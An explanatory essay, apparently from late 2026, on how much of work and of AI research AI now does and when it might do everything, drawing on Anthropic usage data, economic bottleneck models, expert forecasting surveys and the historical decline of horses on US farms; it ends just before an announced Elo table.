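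Anthropic compares these scores with "observed exposure", the share of a job's tasks, weighted by time, for which people make substantial use of its Claude models at work. It calculates this share from conversations with Claude, and use that only assists a person counts half. Observed exposure is 33% in computing and mathematics, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, reports an average of 14% across all US jobs. The average is 22% in what the paper calls cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 1% in the rest.

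Even the 14% figure overstates how much work involves AI, because it counts a task once enough people use Claude for it, no matter how many others do it without AI. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, most of them for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that by mid-2026 people used AI in about a tenth of the cases where it was relevant. On that assumption, people used AI for about 1.4% of the country's work (a tenth of 14%).

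| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics tasks that a language model could make much faster | 94% |
| Computing and mathematics tasks with substantial use of Claude | 33% |
| Tasks in all US jobs with substantial use of Claude | 14% |
| Work in all US jobs that people actually do with AI | About 1.4% |

The figures in the table do not separate what AI can do from what it cannot. Anthropic lists several reasons why people might not use AI for a task it could speed up, including legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to verify the result. Its example is authorizing drug refills, which counts as fully exposed. People also use AI for tasks it does badly. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and adjusted its exposure figures for this.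 Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people use it for.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, the latest in a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies what users get from a conversation. In its chat and Cowork products, the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a third of weekday conversations and almost half of weekend ones were for personal purposes, so these don't correspond to any list of paid tasks.

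How much Claude does alone depends partly on the product people choose. Someone writing a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork typically goes back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, which is built for delegating work, the typical user gives a single instruction. Claude also writes more per turn in conversations about better-paid work, but users take about one and a half times as many turns. People doing better-paid work therefore get more out of Claude without handing the work over completely.

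People use Claude in many occupations, but only to a limited extent. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, people have used it for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. Its users are also not typical workers. About 30% of respondents to the company's latest survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

### How much of AI development does AI do?

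AI companies are a good place to look for high coverage because their main product is code, which language models handle well, and their employees have early access to the best models. They also publish figures about their own work, but they have an interest in making their products look revolutionary, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of developing AI. In September the company published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and development work on a scale by Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At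 AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, 26% was at AL4 (up from less than 1% in February), and none of the areas that Anthropic measured was at AL5. All three figures measure coverage of the same work and differ only in how much human involvement the threshold allows.

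The rise is more informative than the level. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, using Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for this. Such figures also depend heavily on their definitions. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 132 of the company's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Six months later, by the new index, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Both figures could be correct, since the engineers delegated mainly tedious tasks, which may have taken up little of their time. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that automation declined.

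Anthropic also reported in a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR then made its own assessment, with unusually high access to the company, and published it in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. An outside assessment is better than relying on the company's word, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

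OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. The company counted only successful tasks, so agents must have completed a smaller share of all attempts without help. If 70% of attempts succeeded, for example, agents completed less than 35% of attempts without help.

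### From more code to more software

More AI-written code does not necessarily mean that a company gets more done. An October 2026 report by Anthropic on its own workforce compares how much output per employee grew in different jobs between December 2025 and May 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) gives the figures:

| Output per employee | Growth |
|---|---|
| Code commits (saved changes) per engineer | 5.1 times |
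| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices per accounts payable employee | 1.4 times |

The largest increase is in an intermediate output, while the smaller ones are mostly in completed transactions. A deal also needs a customer's agreement. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* mentions sales calls and interviews as work that stays with people. Anthropic was growing very fast in this period, so the extra deals can't all be attributed to AI. The report also acknowledges that more commits do not necessarily mean better code.

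Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside the AI companies. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% in their study, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not increase to match.

### How the remaining time limits the speed-up

A simple formula explains why large gains on some tasks can lead to small gains overall. If AI makes a share *s* of the working time in a process instantaneous, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process takes 1 − *s* of its old time. It therefore becomes faster by a factor of

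speed-up = 1/(1 − *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the covered work becomes *k* times faster instead of instantaneous, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

| Share of working time that AI covers | Speed-up if that work is instantaneous | Speed-up if that work is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

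The difference between AI doing 99% and 100% of tasks is enormous if it works instantly, but hardly matters if it is only ten times as fast as people. The last few tasks therefore matter more as AI gets faster at the others.

The coding study fits the formula if writing code makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Coding 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase, would then make releases 1.3 times as frequent if nothing else changed. This is only a consistency check, because 180% was the upper end of the estimates and developers may also have lacked ideas or customers for more releases.

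Anthropic's failure to find a doubling is also unsurprising. AI could double the pace of research just by making some of the work instantaneous, but only if that work took up half of the researchers' time. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.4. The total speedup could be larger, because AI presumably also speeds up much of the work on which it collaborates.

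At Anthropic, human response time increasingly limits how fast work with AI agents gets done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the agents became infinitely fast but people responded no faster, sessions would speed up by a factor of only 1.25. Engineers get around this by running many sessions at once, but their attention limits how many they can handle. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes" that all needed something.

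The formula also shows why it matters whether one counts tasks or hours. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how workers in almost every US occupation divide their time. They combined survey data on how often people do each task with a language model's judgments about which of two tasks takes longer. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed to AI, including keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, but those tasks take up only 16% of their working time. If AI did all of them instantly, a therapist could see 1.2 times as many clients, whereas the share of tasks would suggest 1.8 times as many. Exposure implies only that AI could double the speed of these tasks, which would raise the number of clients by about 9%. In the most exposed occupations, counting tasks underestimates the gain, because the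 exposed tasks take up a larger share of working time than of the task list.

AI can also add to the remaining work. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions that employees spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If AI covers 90% of a process but checking its work takes 5% of the original time, the process becomes 6.7 times faster rather than 10.

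### Weak links in the economy

Under Amdahl's law, a process needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. An economy is more flexible because people use more of whatever becomes cheaper. If a lawyer can produce drafts at almost no cost, a client may ask for more drafts and fewer meetings. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when proportions are fixed and rises as it gets easier to replace one task's output with another's.

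Korinek and colleagues combine the outputs of all tasks with a standard formula:

*Y* = ( Σ ω<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1/σ</sup> × *y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> )<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here *Y* is total output, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of task *i*, and ω<sub>*i*</sub> is that task's initial share of spending. They set σ at 0.5, which reduces the formula to *Y* = 1/Σ(ω<sub>*i*</sub>²/*y*<sub>*i*</sub>). If the output of any one task falls towards zero, total output does too, even if every other task becomes free. Economists call a necessary task that limits the whole process this way a weak link.

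In a simplified economy, AI does a share *s* of the tasks at no cost, and everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining ones. If σ is below 1, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>. When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law.

| Elasticity σ | AI covers 50% | AI covers 90% | AI covers 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 18 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
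| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

These are theoretical maximums, since AI is never free and people don't change jobs instantly. But they show that the importance of the last tasks depends on σ as well as on coverage. Output stays limited until AI covers every task if σ is below 1, but has no limit at any level of coverage if σ is 1 or more.

The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is rather thin. Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they report other estimates both below and above 1. Charles Jones, a co-author, assumes an even lower value in separate work with Christopher Tonetti. The elasticity may also change, because as a human step becomes relatively more expensive, firms have more reason to redesign their products and procedures to need less of it.

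In the same model, if σ is 0.5 and AI cuts the cost of nine-tenths of the work to a hundredth of its earlier level relative to wages, output grows about 28-fold and the remaining tasks go from 10% of all spending to 53%. More than half of all spending then goes to work that only people do, even though AI has become better than people at most tasks. This lasts only as long as there are remaining tasks, so the move from "most" to "all" could affect wages much more than any earlier step of the same size.

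### When quality matters more than quantity

In another kind of model, a single bad step ruins the product. Economists call it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The product's value is proportional to the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If ten steps each have a quality of 0.9, the product has a quality of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.35. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect, the product's quality rises to 0.9, and the remaining shortfall comes entirely from the last step. Perfecting that step then adds 0.10, whereas perfecting it first would have added only 0.04.

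Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied this idea to AI. In such models, workers can also spend the time they save on the steps they still do. In a simple example, a worker divides the day equally between two steps, and the quality of each step equals the share of the day spent on it. Each step has a quality of 0.5, so the product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. AI then takes over one step and does it no better than the worker did, at 0.5. The worker now spends the whole day on the other step, which raises its quality to 1 and doubles the product's quality to 0.5.

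Partial automation can therefore make a human worker more valuable even when the AI is mediocre. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this kind of theory describes the best way to divide working time, not how people do divide it. Some of the people Anthropic's economists interviewed in late 2026 had found other uses for that time. *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit, mentions a manager who complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs.

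### Bottlenecks that suddenly give way

In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a case in which AI did nearly all of a demanding job. Cochrane reviews combine many medical studies to establish what is known about a treatment. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, which would traditionally take about twelve work-years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to handle the exceptions.

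That is close to the 99% row of the speed-up table. If the exceptions took a person 1% of the original twelve years, they would need about six weeks, and the two days of computing would add little to the total. Cutting twelve years to six weeks would still be a transformation for anyone who needs reviews, but it would not let anyone run the process without people.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. AI can help find promising drugs faster, but researchers running a clinical trial still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see what happens. Even an AI better than people at every task in drug development would have to wait. So 100% coverage of tasks is not the same as *s* = 100% in the formula, because part of the time may be spent waiting rather than working.

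Other bottlenecks disappear abruptly. AI could summarize a book more than a year before it could make good slides about one, because it had to build the slides by writing code. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw a whole slide with legible text. Presentations improved at once, although the model that summarized the book had changed little.

Amdahl's law helps explain these lurches. When AI covers work that took 90% of the time, removing a bottleneck that takes up another 5% raises the speed-up from 10 times to 20 times. The same improvement at the start would have made the process only about 1.05 times faster. Developers thus have the most to gain from fixing whatever obstacle is left, and slow progress up to that point doesn't mean that the next step will be slow. Mollick expects many more lurches, but he also observes that each one so far has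 left new edges where people are needed. That fairly describes the past few years, but it gives no reason to think that the supply of such edges is unlimited.

### Large effects without full coverage

Even with these limits, the economic effects could be large before AI can do everything. Korinek and colleagues modeled three scenarios for the US economy in 2030, which differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how disruptive it is for workers. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, economic growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment across the whole workforce is nearly 12% in that scenario.

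| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all US work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all US work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Cognitive occupations make up 62.4% of employment. In the extreme scenario, AI can therefore affect about 80% of cognitive work, and people use it for about 48%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, describes AI in this scenario as more productive than people at the "vast majority" of knowledge-work tasks. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so people still do the physical work.

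The 32% rise in GDP in the extreme scenario is consistent with the limits on speed-up, since the simple formula gives a 43% increase in output when 30% of all work becomes instantaneous. But no such formula limits how many people lose their jobs, and in this scenario cognitive occupations shed workers faster than other occupations hire them. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere are 34% higher. The remaining tasks become more valuable, as the weak-link model predicts, but many of the people who lose their jobs aren't qualified to do them. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

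These outcomes depend on pessimistic assumptions about the labour market as well as on AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people, and displaced workers find it much harder to switch occupations than today. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Anthropic thinks the extreme one would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the model considered it more of a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 because research still depends on physical tasks. The researchers think this is probably a lower bound.

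A growth rate of 15% is also far above what most experts expect. Those who took part in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* predicted growth of around 4% a year even if AI surpassed people on many cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the forecasts, points out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Still, 4% is about twice the rate that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI.

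Early signs of the effect on jobs also come from AI doing only part of the work. For the study that Qubit describes, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies. Only two companies had eliminated an entire role because of automation and laid somebody off. But two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut back on contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer service staff. All the companies were Anthropic's customers and the sample was not random, so these proportions don't apply to the economy as a whole. They do show how AI can reduce the demand for workers without being able to do anyone's entire job. For example, if AI does a third of a six-person team's work, the company can put off hiring a seventh person, and the existing six can take on whatever AI can't do.

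## What experts and workers expect

Data on how people use AI today can't show when AI will do the remaining tasks, so any date has to come from a forecast. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The researchers expect machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by about the 2040s. Puzzlingly, they expect machines to be able to do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL) more than half a century later.

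### Two dates for much the same event

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% (2,052) responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

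| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2116 (median individual answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts sets the same standard of quality and cost for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It could come earlier, because people also do tasks that belong to no occupation.

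The delay is harder to understand because the median researcher in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, also saw an 80% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within thirty years of HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect AI to outperform people at AI research for two generations while some occupations still cannot be automated.

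The gap between the expected dates for HLMI and FAOL has narrowed from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But researchers have shortened both waits roughly in proportion. Measured from the year of each survey, the expected wait for FAOL was 3.8 times the wait for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

### Why the dates might differ

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants get the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so the 69-year gap between the answers doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory ones. But AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, according to its *FAQ*, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average. Since 774 people answered the FAOL question in 2023, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the cause is probably something about the questions or the analysis.

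The method of combining answers may contribute to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. A small change in the answers can greatly shift the date at which the combined curve reaches 50%. Suppose 55% of respondents were certain of 2045 and the rest were certain of 2150. The average curve would pass 50% in 2045, but if a tenth of all respondents switched to the later date, it would not pass 50% until 2150. Real answers are less extreme, and the 2023 results suggest that this is not the main cause of the gap. The dates for a 10% chance, which depend much less on the latest answers, were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, so the wait for FAOL was also about three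 and a half times as long at that probability.

The questions also differ in their instructions and placement. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if researchers expected science to stall for decades. The FAOL question follows others about particular occupations, including AI researcher. Someone who has just imagined a whole job may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. AI Impacts could test this by changing the order of the questions.

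Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. An expectation of slow progress in robotics would then explain the later date. Other experts, however, don't seem to expect progress to be that slow. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a combined 61% chance to the two faster of three scenarios for 2030. Even the slower of those two includes robots that wash dishes as quickly as people and robotaxis that can drive anywhere a person can. Plenty of manual work would remain, but such progress is hard to reconcile with many more decades passing before machines can do it.

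Other respondents may have estimated when firms will actually replace people, although the question concerns only what is feasible. As a rough guide to the delay, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread. Replacing people in every occupation would take longer, so this misreading could explain a good part of the gap if enough respondents made it.

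People also may not take "every task" literally. A researcher may picture a long list of ordinary tasks and consider it enough for AI to do nearly all of them. Asked about "every occupation", a researcher may look for exceptions instead, and a single one, such as midwifery or bomb disposal, can lead to a later date. On this reading, the HLMI answers are really about "most tasks", the FAOL answers are about "all", and the 56 years are the researchers' estimate of the time between them. The survey can't confirm this, because the two questions went to different people. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself considers the reason for the gap unclear.

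### What the gap does to either date

The gap makes both dates poor estimates of when AI will be able to do everything. Changing the wording of the question moves the answer by 56 years, while the HLMI date moved by five years in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. The trend is still informative because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Researchers clearly expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, though exactly what they expect is uncertain.

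Quoting 2042 alone hides this problem. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts admitted that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about FAOL. Adamczewski's reanalysis combines the two questions, which is reasonable if they describe the same event and the answers differ only because of framing. But if one group was thinking of "most" and the other of "all", a date halfway between them, around 2070, is not a forecast of either. The 2042 date is more credible as a forecast of very broad ability than of complete coverage. The 2098 date mainly shows how unsure researchers become when they picture whole jobs.

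### Other forecasts, other definitions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the public and superforecasters, who have a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It could therefore fail at a tenth of those tasks in each occupation and still count as AGI.

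The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' 50% date to about 2057, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

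This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it excludes physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks and allows a higher cost. But it is stricter in requiring a commercial product and a comparison with unusually good professionals. On balance one would expect it to be met first, yet the panel's date is about fifteen years later than the one for HLMI, even though the panel answered more than a year after the HLMI respondents, when AI had improved considerably. Evidently, who answers and how the question is worded can matter as much as the definition. The institute asked about only one definition of AGI, so we can't tell from its results how much a stricter one would change the date.

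The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about a weaker and a stronger general AI. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected the weaker one in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032, only about four years later. The stronger version has harder tests and also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. But a system could pass either set of tests and still be unable to do many jobs, so the four-year gap is not an estimate of the time between AI doing most tasks and doing all of them.

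Some researchers think AGI is already here, if it is defined loosely enough. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the result differs greatly from the panel's estimate of a 25% chance by 2039.

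| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | Pass a fixed set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Pass harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
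| AI Impacts, FAOL | Every occupation | 2098 |

People easily lose these distinctions when they summarize forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) has "all" in its title but uses a definition that requires only "most purely cognitive labor" to be automatable. It also acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters it compares only loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts instead asked about every task. If it had asked about most professions, a long gap between HLMI and full automation would not be puzzling.

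### Anthropic's staff and other workers

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that more than half of its staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers.

The two groups were thinking about different jobs. Many of Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while US workers include nurses and roofers. But this can't explain the whole difference, because cognitive occupations employ about 62% of US workers. Even if nobody outside those occupations expected such a change, only 8% of the workers in them would. Anthropic's staff also see what new models can do before the public does. However, they may know little about how other workplaces, such as insurance offices, operate, and their answers concern only their own jobs.

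Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in their company's success, and people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join one. Other workers have a stake in their skills staying valuable. Academics have less direct experience of unreleased models and perhaps less to gain from high expectations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The interviews can't show which group is closer to the truth.

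AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few company researchers. Portfolio reports that they publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner. Both biases would make the survey's dates later than the average view in the field, and too late if the missing researchers are right to expect HLMI sooner.

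People who already use AI fall between Anthropic's staff and the general workforce. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, their expectations about the pace of progress were much the same regardless of experience, location or profession. But Anthropic found that these users' estimates of what AI can do were systematically higher than the use it observed, and its survey over-represented heavier AI users.

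Someone who expects AI to do 80% of their current work may still expect to be busy with the other 20% and with whatever new tasks arise. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They similarly expected many people to keep working, forecasting that 55% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62% today. They attributed only about half of that decline to AI.

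### How earlier forecasts have fared

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI were far too early. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car within eight years. More recent forecasts have often been too late. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do so by about 2023.

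A newer forecast already looks too cautious. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from the Mythos result to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so if the length doubled every four to seven months, AI would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

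The date for HLMI has also moved earlier in each new survey. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest they had adjusted too slowly. Three revisions are not many, and the largest came in 2023, when AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six. The individual forecasters FutureSearch follows have been less consistent. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

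None of this tests forecasts about the last tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record on AGI itself, and AI Impacts treats its own dates as rough estimates. The forecasts that people can check so far are mostly about tasks AI has learned to do, such as writing essays and software. Researchers who were too pessimistic about those tasks could still be too optimistic about the rest.

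## Historical analogies: horses, chess and gradual replacement

Forecasters have no track record on the last tasks to be automated, but there are historical cases in which machines eventually took over almost all the work. Horses are a common example in arguments about AI and work. Maxwell Tabarrok reports in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that asking about horses was one of the most common responses to his argument that AGI would not make human labour worthless.

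*Horses* (2025) is a five-minute talk by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired. He gave it that summer and put it on his website in December. In his account, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. As Jones puts it, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." He says chess followed the same pattern. Computers gained 50 points a year for forty years on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%.

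His third example is his own work. In 2024, a large part of his job was answering technical questions from new employees. He and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 a month. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, he was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of his own cost. He notes that these questions were only part of his job. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less time.

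If the 80% also applies to his colleagues, Claude took over about 3,200 questions a month from them. The other 26,800 were new, presumably because asking had become easier and the company was growing. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes Jones's chart of these numbers, in which human answers decline gradually while Claude's rise sharply. The example shows that AI can take over one task within months, but not how much of a researcher's job AI took over as a result. By Anthropic's index, Claude still led almost none of the company's research and development in February 2026.

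### What the farm census shows

US horse numbers fell a long way, but more slowly than Jones says. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a US Department of Agriculture table of farm census results, gives these totals:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
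| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses and mules fell by 60%, not 90%. Horses alone also fell by 60%, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. It took from 1920 to 1959 for the number of horses and mules to fall by nearly 90%. Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 had disappeared "not very long after". That would leave about 1.8 million, and farms still had more than that in 1959.

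Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each of the four periods, so the census shows a nearly linear decline with no sudden drop. The percentage losses grow because the total was shrinking.

A collapse like the one Jones describes did happen among horses off farms, but it was over before Jones's two decades begin. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), an economic history of the American tractor, cites estimates of 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, an 89% fall in fifteen years.

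Counting animals also makes the change on farms look slower than the decisions behind it, because a horse lives for many years and the total can stay high long after breeding stops being worthwhile. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When this ratio fell, breeders quickly produced fewer foals. By the mid-1920s, the leading breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. Horses made up only 15–30% of the pulling power farms added, except in the worst years of the Depression. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

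Jones is therefore more accurate about investment than about the number of horses. The same delay can occur with jobs. A company that stops hiring may keep most of its staff for years, so employment figures can look stable even after managers have decided they need fewer people.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

The Elo scale shows how steady progress can lead to a fairly quick change in results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

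expected score = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

The table applies this to a computer that gains 50 points a year on a grandmaster whose rating stays the same.

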